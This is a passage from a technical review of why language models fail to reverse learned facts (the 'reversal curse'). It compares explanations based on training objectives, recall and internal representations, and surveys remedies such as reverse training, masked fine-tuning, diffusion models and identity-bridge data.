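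The lack of a gap does point to left-to-right processing, but it can't show whether the problem is in storing a fact or retrieving it, because the diffusion model differs in both how it learns and how it answers. Hiding A while B is visible trains the model to predict A from B, which next-token training omits. The training text also differed. The researchers broke up many of the paragraphs for the diffusion model so that it could not fill in hidden text by copying from a neighbouring sentence. They regard the result as only qualitative because their method for fine-tuning diffusion models was not yet mature.

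### Having both the fact and the rule

Even if models learn both the rule and the fact, they may not be able to combine them without help. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether a model had learned each one. They trained a 12-layer model from scratch on a dataset that gives all but 200 of its facts in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues later reused this dataset. An eighth of the training examples contained a fact and its reversal together, which gave the model practice in reversing a sentence it could see.

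For the 200 facts without a reversal in training, the model could recall the forward statement in new contexts, and it could reverse a fact when the forward statement was in the prompt. But when it had to produce the reversal from its weights alone, it scored close to zero across four runs. So the model could not reverse these facts from memory, even though it could recite them and could reverse a sentence it was shown.

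A second task suggests that the problem is wider than word order. The researchers made up 4,096 codebooks, each a table that translates 40 symbols into others. The model learned to recite the tables and to encode messages with them. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the table but never in the training messages. The model could encode those symbols when the table was in the prompt, but not when it had to rely on the table in its weights.

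The name "latent learning" comes from experiments with rats in the 1920s. Rats that had explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty went quickly to the food or water once they needed it. The researchers argue that language models mostly lack this ability to store information for a use that their training did not require.

Putting the training document back in the prompt solved both tasks. Irrelevant documents and larger training batches gave no such benefit. The method also depended on training data that included examples of a fact and its reversal in the same document. Without these examples, a model given the right document reversed the fact only about 12% of the time.

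This gives the recall view some support, because the model can reverse the fact when it appears in its context. But the researchers chose the document for the model, so their experiment didn't test whether the model could find it. A search engine can find a sentence from either end, since matching words has no direction. The experiment doesn't show that the weights contain anything the model could find by starting from B.

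### Is the fact stored or only half stored?

Calderon and colleagues defend the recall view for current models, describing the problem as "lost keys" rather than "empty shelves". A passage-completion check indicated that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts. Without thinking, the models still could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of the facts. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. The researchers compare this to having a word on the tip of the tongue. They also interpret the gap between direct and reverse questions, which disappears in multiple choice, as a failure to recall stored facts.

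Their evidence that recall is a large problem in general is good, but it is less decisive for reversed questions. The storage check uses Wikipedia's order, so it doesn't show whether the model has stored anything it can use in the reverse direction. Multiple-choice questions again list the candidates, so a model can check each one in the trained order, and a model that thinks before answering may propose the candidates itself. Many of the facts had probably also appeared in both orders in the training data.

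Facts that a model has seen in only one order are a cleaner test. For such facts, Berglund and colleagues compared the correct name with random names and found no sign of even a weak reverse link. To fit this result, the recall view has to say that the model can retrieve the fact only from A, which differs little from the claim that next-token training stored a prediction from A to B.

A model that has learned a fact in only one direction can do more than repeat the training sentence. Lin and colleagues' models compared stored descriptions with an unfamiliar question, and the models trained on family relations answered questions using a relation word that the training text had never applied to that pair. Even allowing for shortcuts, the models stored something more flexible than a fixed string of words.

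On a stronger version of the view, the model stores one fact and lacks only a way to reach it from B. But in later work on remedies, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that even models that had learned to reverse appeared to store the two directions as separate entries. This suggests that the remedies added a second record of the fact rather than a second route to the first record.

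## The view that models store no single concept of a fact

Someone who knows that George Washington was the first President of the United States uses the same idea of Washington whether his name comes at the start or the end of a sentence. Some researchers attribute the reversal curse to the lack of such a shared idea in language models. A model represents a name as a vector, a list of numbers that each layer revises. The vector it forms when reading a name may have little in common with the vector it uses to produce that name. If so, learning something about one teaches the model almost nothing about the other.

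Under both this view and the missing-practice account, training on "A is B" usually does little to teach a model "B is A". However, this view implies that a model with one representation for both roles could reverse facts after ordinary next-token training.

### Reading at the bottom, predicting at the top

Grosse and colleagues suggested why the two representations might stay separate. Words enter a transformer at the bottom of a stack of layers, which turn them into increasingly abstract representations, and the top layers then determine the details of the next word. The model therefore represents a phrase it has read mainly in the lower layers and a phrase it is about to produce mainly in the upper ones.

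| Text | Lower layers represent | Upper layers produce |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "The first President of the United States was George Washington" | the office | the name |
| Matched order: "America's first President was George Washington" | the office | the name |
| Flipped order: "George Washington was the first President of the United States" | the name | the office |

When the model trains on the flipped sentence, it reads "George Washington" before it predicts "first President". Training can make those words more likely by changing the lower layers so that their representation of the name carries more information about the presidency, and by changing the upper layers so that they turn this information into the words "first President".

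To answer the query, the model has to do the opposite, representing the office in its lower layers and producing "George" in its upper layers. Neither change helps much with that. A matched document changes the network in the places the query uses, even if it is worded differently, because the lower layers can give two phrases for the same office similar representations.

Grosse and colleagues hypothesize that a network whose layers do not share weights must separately represent the entities it has read and those it is predicting, so updating one representation does not directly update the other. They did not test this.

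Another of their measurements gives it some indirect support. They recomputed influence using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers of their 52-billion-parameter model. For one query, with the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion "the Consumer Price Index", the top documents for the lower and upper thirds repeated the words of the completion. The top document for the middle third was a passage on trade deficits, personal income and house prices that does not name the index.

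This fits the idea that the early and late layers of the network deal with particular words. But if the middle layers hold more general information, a single representation there could in principle be used both to read a name and to produce it. The layer explanation gives a reason why this doesn't happen automatically, but it doesn't show that it's impossible.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) tested weight sharing on a problem other than reversal, in which a model had to combine stored facts. When the first four layers shared their parameters with the last four, the model generalised to cases outside its training distribution, although much more slowly than to cases within it. This supports the premise that knowledge stored in some layers may be unavailable in others, but it doesn't show that sharing layers would let a model reverse a fact.

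### Facts as keys and values

Two older lines of work, from 2021 and 2022, suggest that individual layers also store facts in one direction. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described the feed-forward part as a key-value memory. In simplified form,

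output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, kᵢ is a key, vᵢ is the value paired with it, and f is a function whose output is zero or small when x and the key do not match. When x matches a key, the layer adds the paired value to its output, which can make particular next words more likely.

Suppose one key matches the phrase "the first President of the United States" and its value makes "Washington" more likely. A prompt that begins with "George Washington" produces a different x that does not match this key, so the layer does not use the pair. *DiffER* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that reaching a value does not trigger its key. To answer the reverse question, the layer would need a second pair, with the name as the key and the office as the value.

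Meng and colleagues applied a similar view in 2022 with ROME, a method that edits a single fact in a trained model by changing the weights of a feed-forward layer. Such edits can show whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each direction. If it stored a single record of who is married to whom, changing that record would change the answers in both directions.

Editing a fact in one direction did not carry over to the reverse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trace this finding to Thibodeau's 2022 investigation of ROME, a year before the term "reversal curse" appeared, and write that all editing algorithms share the problem. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduced BAKE, a benchmark that measures whether a model can recall an edited fact in reverse. Putting the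 new fact in the prompt helped somewhat, but the researchers found that this could not replace a lasting edit.

The editing evidence for this view is weaker than it first appears, because the editing method partly causes the failure to reverse. An editor such as ROME uses the subject of a sentence as a key and stores a new value for it. A long training run changes every layer and has more ways to connect the two directions of a fact.

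*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model can express the reverse prediction from whether a stored fact can be reached from the reverse question. A diffusion model can express the reverse prediction because it can predict A with B in view. But an edit fitted to one key may not take effect when a question starts from the other side of the statement, so the proposed editing method builds keys from both sides.

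A model whose architecture can read in both directions may still recall a fact in only one direction. Proposed explanations for the remaining failures in diffusion models include entity fragmentation, asymmetries in the data or the relations, and the extent to which forward and reverse questions share representations.

### The binding problem

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Wang and Sun conjecture that transformers have a difficulty with concepts similar to the binding problem in the brain, and that the reversal curse is one symptom of it. The binding problem is the much older question of how the brain joins the right features into one object. Different parts of the brain process colour, shape and position, yet a person who looks at a red square and a blue circle doesn't normally see a blue square.

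Wang and Sun identify two causes of the reversal curse. One is inconsistency, meaning that a transformer represents the same concept differently depending on its role, for instance as the subject it has read or as the object it has to predict. Grosse and colleagues proposed something similar, but Wang and Sun make the claim about concepts in general.

The other cause is entanglement, in which the representations of separate concepts overlap. Suppose the vectors for two people's names each have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6. In a simple model that scores names by dot products, a step that raises the first name's score also raises the second's by 60% as much. With many such overlaps, a model might have a consistent representation of each person and still be unable to pick out the right one.

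A name's representation when the model reads it should therefore overlap with its representation when the model predicts it, but the representations of different names should not overlap. The proofs of weight asymmetry described earlier assumed that different words have nearly independent vectors, which would avoid entanglement but leave nothing to connect the two sides of a fact.

Wang and Sun report experiments that support both conjectures, and they used the diagnosis to design a model based on JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture. A JEPA model has an encoder, which turns a piece of input into a vector, and a predictor, which learns to predict the vector for a missing piece rather than the next token. Because the prediction target is itself an encoding, the model's predictions and its encoded inputs are the same kind of object. If the model encodes an entity consistently,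 it no longer needs separate representations of that entity for input and output.

This design reversed facts without specialised data or access to later text. Wang and Sun then added memory layers that support disentangled representations of concepts, which improved generalisation further. The remedy for each proposed cause helped, which is evidence for their diagnosis.

It is less clear what the design shows about the training objective. Predicting vectors instead of tokens changes both the objective and the representation, so a comparison with an ordinary model cannot separate their effects. The design's success does count against a strict version of the practice-based account, which holds that a model must train on the reverse prediction itself, because the design does not use the usual ways of providing that training.

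Wang and Sun also acknowledge that people had to provide some of the structure, and they call designing models that learn such binding "with less human scaffolding" a challenge for future work. Their model is therefore better evidence that suitable representations allow reversal than that a chatbot would develop those representations from ordinary web text.

### Standard models that learned to reverse

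Kim and colleagues kept the standard architecture and objective. They generated 1,000 families of ten people and wrote each fact as a short line, such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall", meaning that Emily's husband is Julian. For half of the families, the training text contained all 36 facts. For the other half, it omitted every statement of who someone's father or mother was but still listed each parent's sons and daughters. The test asked for the missing parents, so a model had to go from child to parent when the text about that family had gone only from parent to child.

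They trained 27 transformers from scratch, each with 12 layers and about 206 million parameters, on the same text and with the same next-token objective. The models differed in their random seed and in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step and so discourages solutions that require large ones. All 27 learned the training text perfectly. With weight decay below 1.0, every model did badly on the missing parents. At higher values, some models still failed and others answered almost perfectly.

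Kim and colleagues studied two models more closely, one that scored below 40% on the missing parents and one that scored above 98%. The lower score may be little better than guessing, because family members share a surname and each family has only three candidates for any given relation.

They then looked for a difference inside the two models. For each relation r, they fitted a matrix Mᵣ to the models' internal vectors, so that the score

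sᵀMᵣo

would be 1 if the statement about subject s and object o was true and 0 if it was false. This is a bilinear structure, meaning that the score is linear in each of the two vectors. It matters for reversal because

sᵀMᵣo = oᵀMᵣᵀs

Swapping the rows and columns of a relation's matrix gives the matrix for the inverse relation, so the same numbers represent both directions.

For example, let s be (1, 0), o be (0, 1), and M be the matrix with a 1 in its top right corner and 0 elsewhere. Then sᵀMo = 1. In the other direction, the unchanged matrix gives oᵀMs = 0, while the swapped matrix gives oᵀMᵀs = 1. The simple bilinear model in the weight-asymmetry proof used only the unchanged matrix, which is why its reverse score barely changed.

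Kim and colleagues tested these matrices on families not used to fit them. In the successful model, the matrices' accuracy at identifying the right person peaked at more than 95%, in layers 6 to 9. In the failing model, accuracy stayed low at every layer, often near the one-third expected from guessing. In the successful model, swapping the rows and columns of the "husband" matrix gave a working matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one for "father". Neither operation worked well in the failing model.

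Kim and colleagues fitted and tested the matrices on families whose facts all appeared in the training text. They tested inversion on husbands and wives and on brothers and sisters, but the questions about missing facts concerned parents and children. The inverse of "father" may be "son" or "daughter", so one swapped matrix would not be enough. The successful model had a structure suited to reversal, but the tests don't show directly that it used this structure to find the missing parents.

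In an editing experiment, Kim and colleagues changed a woman's husband from B to another person, B′, by fine-tuning the feed-forward output of a single layer. They edited 50 facts in each model and tried each of the 12 layers. Models that could reverse facts and models that could not both learned the new fact almost perfectly, but only those that could also updated the answers that followed from it, such as who the wife of B′ was. Across models, the best accuracy of the fitted matrices strongly predicted how well an edit spread to these answers (R² = 0.939, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit). The R² could be high partly because the models tend to fall into two groups, those that reverse facts and those that do not.

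The edits spread best from layers 1 to 4, below the layers where the bilinear structure was clearest. Kim and colleagues think this is because the model is still forming its representation of a person in these early layers. So in these models, an edit to an early layer did change the reverse answer. Because they are ordinary decoders, the separation that Grosse and colleagues described appears to be a common result of training but not a necessary one.

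Kim and colleagues used only clean, synthetic data, and they say they have not established how common such structures are in large pretrained models. Weight decay is another reason for caution, because all of their models failed when it was below 1, and GPT-3 was trained with a value of 0.1.

### One explanation at two levels

The training objective determines which predictions a model is trained on, and the representation determines how much training on one prediction improves another. In the toy model of the Astrobia sentences, training on "N D" did not strengthen the link from D to N because the weights for the two directions were in separate rows. Shared weights would have allowed some transfer under the same objective. On this reading, the factorization account explains why the model is not trained directly on the reverse prediction, and the representational account explains why training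 on the forward prediction does not improve the reverse one.

The accounts conflict only if one is taken to be a complete explanation. Kim and colleagues trained 27 models with the same objective on the same text, and some reversed facts while others didn't. A theory based only on which tokens a model predicts from which contexts cannot explain that difference.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* hints at how ordinary training could build a shared representation. The added sentences, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", link a name as input to the same name as output. In the paper's proof, where the weights W are a product of two matrices, gradient descent favours a W with a small nuclear norm, a measure that is lower when fewer independent patterns make up the matrix.

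A single pair is enough to show the effect if we leave out relation words. Let W be a matrix with one column for each input name and one row for each output name, and require every trained link to have a strength of 1.

- After training on "A → B" alone, the nuclear norm is 1 + |t|, where t is the strength of the unpractised link from B to A. The smallest value is at t = 0, so the reverse link stays absent.
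- After training on "A → B", "A → A" and "B → B", the norm is about 2.24 at t = 0 and exactly 2 at t = 1. The simplest solution now includes the reverse link.

At t = 1, all four entries are equal, so a single pattern accounts for the whole matrix. In effect, the model has one representation of the pair. This example omits the relation words, which let the model choose between A and B when it reads B.

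Weight decay may have pushed Kim and colleagues' models the same way. When a matrix is the product of two others, penalising the squared size of the two factors amounts to penalising the nuclear norm of their product. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* also found that larger weight decay led models to generalise sooner. Extending the argument from one matrix to a 12-layer network is speculative, but it would explain why weight decay can affect whether a model reverses a fact, even though it adds no information about that fact.

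Models probably do not need a shared representation of a fact to reverse it. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models trained to predict in both directions could reverse facts while apparently storing each direction as a separate entry. A model with a suitable internal structure can also reverse facts without direct training on the reverse direction.

An experiment could separate the accounts more sharply by starting with a large pretrained model and a set of new facts, each stated only as "A is B". One group of copies would train on these sentences with the usual objective. Another would train with an added penalty whenever the model's vector for a name differed between reading the name and producing it. Neither group would ever predict A with B in the context in training, and the penalty would apply only to sentences about unrelated people.

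If only the second group could then answer "Who is B?", the representation would be at fault, since both groups had the same practice. If both groups failed even though the penalty had aligned the vectors, a shared representation of names would not be enough, and the case that models need direct practice on the reverse prediction would be much stronger.

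## What successful remedies show about how facts are stored

Several groups have built models that answer reversed questions by changing the training text, the training objective or the network. Their results bear on two disputes: whether the failure is inherent in models that read from left to right, and whether a model that can answer in both directions stores a single record of the fact or a separate one for each direction.

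### Training on reversed text

The simplest remedy trains the model on a reversed copy of every document as well as the original. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, compared four kinds of reversed copy. The first reverses the order of the tokens, and the second the order of the words. The third also reverses the words, but uses software that recognises names to keep each name in its normal order. The fourth cuts the text into random pieces of up to k tokens and reverses the order of the pieces, but not the tokens inside them.

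Reversing the word order while keeping names whole turns a sentence that starts with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother into one that starts with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "born was Cruise". The model still reads from left to right, but now has to predict the son's name after reading the mother's.

Golovneva and colleagues tried training on reversed copies of the text, using facts about invented entities whose names were strings of code words. The original text stated every fact forwards and half of them backwards too. They then tested the model on the missing backward statements.

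| Extra copy in training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed word by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Names kept whole | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random pieces of up to 2 words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Random pieces of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Word-by-word reversal failed on longer names, probably for the reason Kitouni and colleagues gave for token reversal. Random pieces worked reliably only when a piece could be as long as the name.

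The same thing happened with Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. When the training facts put the name first, keeping names whole raised a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's accuracy on the reversed questions from 0% to 89.7%, and random pieces raised it to 99.0%. When the description came first, the model had to answer the reversed questions by producing a whole description from a name. Accuracy was then only 6.0% with names kept whole and 70.0% with random pieces of up to 25 tokens.

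Reverse training also helped a little in pretraining. When asked to name a parent's celebrity child, a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens in both directions gave the right answer at least once in ten attempts on 10.4% of questions. A model trained with the same amount of computation on two trillion ordinary tokens did so on 3.9%. On nine standard benchmarks, though, the reverse-trained model averaged 47.6% and the ordinary one 49.4%.

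A further experiment, on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, gives more evidence about storage. After training on reversed text that kept names whole, a model given all six facts about a person produced the full name 99.0% of the time. When asked only for the last name, it was right 0.3% of the time. After word-by-word reversal, the scores were 0.0% for full names and 99.3% for last names, because the last name then comes first. None of the models could name the person from a birth date alone. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes near the end of a reversed biography, so the model learns to predict it from all the facts together.

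If the model had looked up the person and then read off whatever the question asked for, both forms of the name should have been available. What the remedy added looks more like a second memorised sequence, which the model can enter only at its beginning. (Forward facts have the same weakness, as the trouble with birth years showed.)

### Hiding words in a copy of the text

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) avoid training on reversed text, which is ungrammatical. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, they put a copy of each document into the prompt with some of its tokens hidden, then train the model to write out the original. If the document is "A is B" and the copy hides A, the model reads "(blank) is B" before it writes "A is B". This trains an unmodified left-to-right model to predict A from B using ordinary next-token prediction.

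The table gives forward / reversed scores for Llama 3.1 8B. Each score is the share of words in the right answer that appear in the reply, measured at the best point during training. Giving credit for partial matches and reporting the best point both raise the scores somewhat.

| Fine-tuning method | Celebrities, name first | Biographies | Recent Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 37.4 / 0.0 | 12.1 / 0.2 | 37.7 / 28.2 |
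| With paraphrases in the same order | 91.0 / 0.4 | 96.2 / 0.1 | 68.5 / 39.6 |
| With reversed copies, names kept whole | 63.7 / 12.5 | 18.0 / 1.1 | 60.9 / 42.5 |
| With hidden words, no paraphrases | 65.8 / 94.9 | 97.1 / 59.8 | 98.0 / 93.0 |

The Wikipedia column matters most because its facts are about real events. Pan and colleagues collected 94 articles on 2025 events that had no pages before that year, so Llama could have known little about them. It scored 16.4 and 12.7 before fine-tuning. Paraphrases that also reordered the information raised the reversed score to 62.8, compared with 39.6 for paraphrases that kept the order, but this was still far below masked fine-tuning.

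Reverse training did much worse in Pan and colleagues' tests than Golovneva and colleagues reported, scoring 12.5 against 89.7% on the name-first celebrities. The measures differ, but that can't explain such a large gap. Pan and colleagues' version also scored only 11.3 on forward questions about description-first facts, where Golovneva and colleagues' scored 99.7%. A model that has barely learned the facts forwards is a poor test of reversal, so the comparison probably understates how well reverse training works.

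### Diffusion language models

Masked fine-tuning is based on the training of diffusion language models, which also hides words at random. To write a reply, these models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. The best-known example is LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model described in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025).

LLaDA's developers tested it on 496 pairs of consecutive lines from famous Chinese poems. It gave the next line 48.8% of the time and the preceding line 42.4% of the time. GPT-4o scored 82.7% and 34.3%, and Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model of about LLaDA's size, scored 75.9% and 38.0%. The developers describe LLaDA's lead on the reversed task as large and stress that they designed nothing special for that task.

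The 4.4-point margin over Qwen2.5 could easily be chance with 496 pairs. LLaDA's two scores are also close largely because it did badly when asked for the next line. Nobody controlled the training text, so the test can't show what happens to a fact that appears there in only one order.

In controlled tests, diffusion training weakens the reversal curse considerably but does not remove it. *DiffER* continued pretraining the diffusion model LLaDA on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B", then fine-tuned it on questions of the form "A's parent is whom?". The model correctly answered "Who is A's parent?" 92.00% of the time and "Who is B's child?" 46.73% of the time. Jeon and colleagues taught LLaDA similar facts, and it scored 43.7% and 48.3% on the reversed questions, while three left-to-right models scored between 0.5% and 15.9%.

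The 46.73% figure depends heavily on wording. When the fine-tuning question was "A is whose child?", which has the same answer as "A's parent is whom?", LLaDA's accuracy on "Who is B's child?" fell to 0.26%. After fine-tuning on "A's parent is whom?", it answered "Whose child is A?" correctly only 24.45% of the time, even though that question runs in the trained direction. Word order is therefore only part of what limits these models.

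*DiffER* proposes three causes of the reversal curse. The training text has no reversed statements, it never says how "parent" relates to "child", and hiding single tokens can split a name such as "Harry Potter" into parts that the model restores separately. The paper attributes 26.97% of errors to split names. Its remedy hides whole names at once and adds reversed facts and sentences that connect the two relations. In the comparison across question forms, this raised the score from 46.73% to 49.83%, so most of the gap remains.

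### Why one order helps the other

The usual explanation for the diffusion models' advantage is that they practise predicting A from B whenever training hides A. Jeon and colleagues argue that this explanation is insufficient. Hiding A in "A is B" gives "(blank) is B", with B to the right of the blank, whereas the reversed question is "B is (blank)", with B to the left. Practice on one arrangement does not necessarily help with the other.

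They analyse a diffusion model with a single attention layer. There the word B adds to the score of A, as a candidate for the blank, the amount

α · Y(A from B)

Y(A from B) is a stored number for how strongly B supports A as the answer. The factor α is the attention from the blank to B, which depends on B's position. In most current models, position affects only the attention and not the content that a word passes on, so Y(A from B) is the same whether B comes before or after the blank. Training a model to fill the blank in "(blank) is B" raises Y(A from B) and lowers the corresponding number for every wrong answer. The model uses the same stored number to answer "B is (blank)".

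The reversed question is still harder because the model retrieves less of the information it has stored. As an example with invented numbers, let Y(A from B) be 4 after training, and let ten other names have a score of zero. If the attention from the blank to B is 0.8 in the trained arrangement, A scores 3.2 and has a probability of 71%. If the attention is only 0.3 in the other arrangement, A scores 1.2 and its probability is 25%.

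Jeon and colleagues prove that one training step on the forward arrangement, applied to the stored numbers for B, lowers the loss on the reversed one. The proof looks at the product of the two gradients, which is proportional to

(p − e) · (q − e)

where p and q are the model's probabilities for every candidate in the two arrangements, and e is 1 for A and 0 for everything else. For A, both factors are negative, and for every other word both are positive, so each term of the sum is positive. This is the same dot product that served as the influence score in the toy model of the Astrobia sentences, where it came to almost nothing for the link between the description and the name.

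The theory also predicts that the way a model encodes position should matter. An older technique mixes position into the content of each word, so the model has no single Y(A from B) to share. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on pairs of letters in one order, with filler between the two letters, and changed only the way the models encoded position.

| Sequence length | Position mixed into word content | RoPE | ALiBi |
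|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 11.5% | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| 20 tokens | 27.8% | 55.7% | 99.5% |

These are accuracies on the reversed order. RoPE, the standard method in current models, rotates the vectors that determine attention by an angle that depends on distance. ALiBi adds a penalty for distance, so a word's content contributes equally to attention from either side. A one-layer left-to-right model scored 0% in the same task. Only the position method changed between columns, so this is better evidence for the mechanism than the tests on LLaDA, where the researchers could only check that attention, gradients and probabilities moved in the predicted directions.

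Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers only one layer and a small training step, and that it doesn't explain how a model learns that "child" is the inverse of "parent" or when reusing a stored number would produce false reversals.

A one-layer diffusion model that can answer in both directions stores the fact as two entries. To predict A from B, it uses one number, Y(A from B), whether the blank comes before or after B. To predict B from A, it uses a different number, Y(B from A), which rises only when training hides B. Its advantage over a left-to-right model is that hiding words at random trains both numbers, while reading "A is B" from left to right trains only Y(B from A).

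### The Identity Bridge

These remedies all make a model practise predicting A given B, so they don't show whether a left-to-right model could work out the reversal without that practice. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* comes closer to testing this, because it keeps the ordinary model and training objective and adds only training sentences that are true of anyone.

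The theory concerns N couples, each with an A and a B, and a one-layer transformer that weights the name and the relation in a question equally. Every name has an independent embedding. The model stores what it learns about names in a matrix with four blocks.

| | After reading an A | After reading a B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the As | identity block | reverse block |
| Scores for the Bs | forward block | identity block |

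Gradient descent on this model tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that scores every training answer above the alternatives by a fixed margin. Forward facts require large entries for the right partners in the forward block. They don't constrain the reverse block, and in the minimum-norm solution its entry for the right partner equals the entries for all the wrong ones. The first theorem derives the tie described earlier from this equality.

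Adding "A is A" and "B is B" for every name requires large diagonal entries in both identity blocks. The matrix that solves the minimisation then has large diagonal entries in the reverse block too, for the reason shown in the earlier two-name example. A second theorem proves that the right answer now scores higher than every other answer. Both theorems assume that the minimisation has a single solution.

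In the practical test, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters on 100 invented couples. The model never learned to reverse the relation from plain sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and answered "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob" about 60% of the time. It did learn from a rewritten version of these sentences.

| Question | Answer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| "The name of Alice's husband is?" | Bob | training, six copies |
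| "The wife of Alice's husband is?" | Alice | training |
| "The name of Bob is?" | Bob | training |
| "The wife of Bob is?" | Alice | test |

In the theory, the two versions are equivalent because the vector for "Alice's husband" is the vector for Alice plus the vector for "husband". But they behave very differently in Llama, so the proof only partly explains the result. The researchers describe the rewritten task as a form of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines facts from separate training texts. For example, if everyone in the training data who lives in Japan speaks Japanese, a model may infer that another person who lives there does too. In the rewritten task, "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, so the model infers that they have the same wife.

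The accuracy of nearly 50% mentioned earlier comes from the rewritten version, though the paper's conference abstract gives 40%. Both figures are near the top of the range because the researchers used the weight decay that gave the best reversal accuracy. Accuracy was 55% at a weight decay of 0.30, but 12% at 0.15 and 33% at 0.45. The length of the names mattered even more. Accuracy was nearly 100% for single-token numbers, about 50% for ordinary two-token names and about 10% for three-token names.

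Even so, 50% is far above the 1% expected from picking one of the 100 names at random, and no training example put Bob's name in the question and Alice's in the answer. The failure is therefore not inherent in left-to-right models, at least for short names and one-to-one relations.

### Claims to have broken the curse first

The Identity Bridge researchers say that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first method to break the curse in left-to-right models without changing the training procedure or reversing the data. Wang and Sun also claimed to be first, because their design, which predicts vectors instead of tokens, needs no specialised data. The two claims are compatible because Identity Bridge does need specialised data, while Wang and Sun's design changes the training procedure.

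The Identity Bridge relies on specialised data. Somebody has to write the sentences for every fact, and a sentence such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" already gives the model the inverse of "husband". In 2025, Kim and colleagues reported success with models trained on ordinary next-token prediction without such sentences, but their training text did contain other families' facts in both directions. Whether the Identity Bridge was the first remedy to work without reversed data therefore depends on whether examples of that kind count as reversed data.

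The conditions attached to each remedy are easier to compare than the claims.

| Remedy | Where the model practises going from B to A | What the remedy assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed copies | in the reversed text, where B comes first | pieces as long as the answer; enough computation to process the text twice |
| Masked fine-tuning | when it rewrites a document after reading a copy with A hidden | a hidden share that varies widely, so that whole answers are sometimes missing |
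| Diffusion training | when it restores a hidden A with B visible | a different kind of model; position kept out of word content |
| Identity Bridge | nowhere directly | one partner per name, a known inverse relation, short names and carefully chosen weight decay |

Only the last row is relevant to whether a left-to-right model can reverse a fact it was trained on in one direction. The other three show that training in the reverse direction can take less effort than rewriting every document by hand.

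### One entry or two

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internals of models that had learned to reverse facts through either masked language modelling or masked fine-tuning. Both methods scored 0% when training never hid the source entity, the A of "A is B". Their other scores can't be used to rank the two methods, because on nonsense words and fictional celebrities one used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and the other used Gemma 3 (four billion).

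A mirror-image experiment had the same outcome. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked language model on forward statements to predict A and the relation, but never masked B, the second entity. When the model was then asked to complete "A is", it scored 0%. Seeing B in training, even thousands of times, had not taught the model to produce it. They point out that chatbot developers commonly compute the fine-tuning loss only on the answers, which may leave the content of the questions similarly hard to produce.

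The models' answers followed the direction of the relation, which suggests they had learned more than that A and B go together. A model that had learned only a loose association from "femp are more dangerous than glon" might complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", but neither method ever produced this error. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that this could be called real generalisation, with the question of how the facts are stored a matter of implementation.

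To examine storage, researchers recorded the activity of the feed-forward layers just before the model produced the missing entity, once for the forward statement and once for its reverse. They compared the two recordings by cosine distance, which measures how far two vectors differ in direction, and averaged the results over 20 facts. The reverse stayed far from the forward statement in both kinds of model. If training had merged the two into one record, the researchers would have expected them to be closer to each other than to unrelated facts.

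Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether a consistent rule might connect a fact to its reverse even if their vectors are far apart. They subtracted the reverse's vector from the fact's vector, then trained a linear classifier to tell such differences from the differences between a fact and some other fact. With masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from unrelated facts. With masked language modelling, it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same source entity. They conclude that the models store each direction as a separate entry.

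Their account of how the two methods differ is inconsistent. They report from the distances that masked fine-tuning groups facts by source entity more strongly than masked language modelling does, but they report the opposite from the classifier. In both analyses, the reverse fact is not close to the forward fact.

They also state that their conclusion covers only linear structure, so a systematic nonlinear mapping from a fact to its reverse could still exist. But the test can also miss linear mappings. Suppose reversing a fact always turned its vector by 90 degrees. The vector (1, 0) would become (0, 1), a difference of (1, −1), and (−1, 0) would become (0, −1), a difference of (−1, 1). These differences cancel out, so the classifier would find no common direction, although a single linear rule connects every fact to its reverse. Some distance between the vectors for a fact and its reverse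 is also unavoidable, because the model is about to write B in one case and A in the other. The matrices that Kim and colleagues fitted, which work in both directions when their rows and columns are swapped, might therefore look like two entries on these measurements.

The Identity Bridge qualifies another of their conclusions, that reversal requires training to make the source entity a prediction target. Alice is a target in the added sentences, so the requirement holds as stated. But the model predicts her name from "Alice's husband" and never from "Bob", so training can meet the requirement without having the model produce A from B.

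Kim and colleagues' editing test would be a more direct way than comparing vectors to check whether a model that learned to reverse through masking stores a fact as one record or two. If the model kept its old answers in one direction after the fact was edited in the other, it would hold two records. Retraining the model on a corrected document with the same masking method could not show this, because it would rewrite both records.

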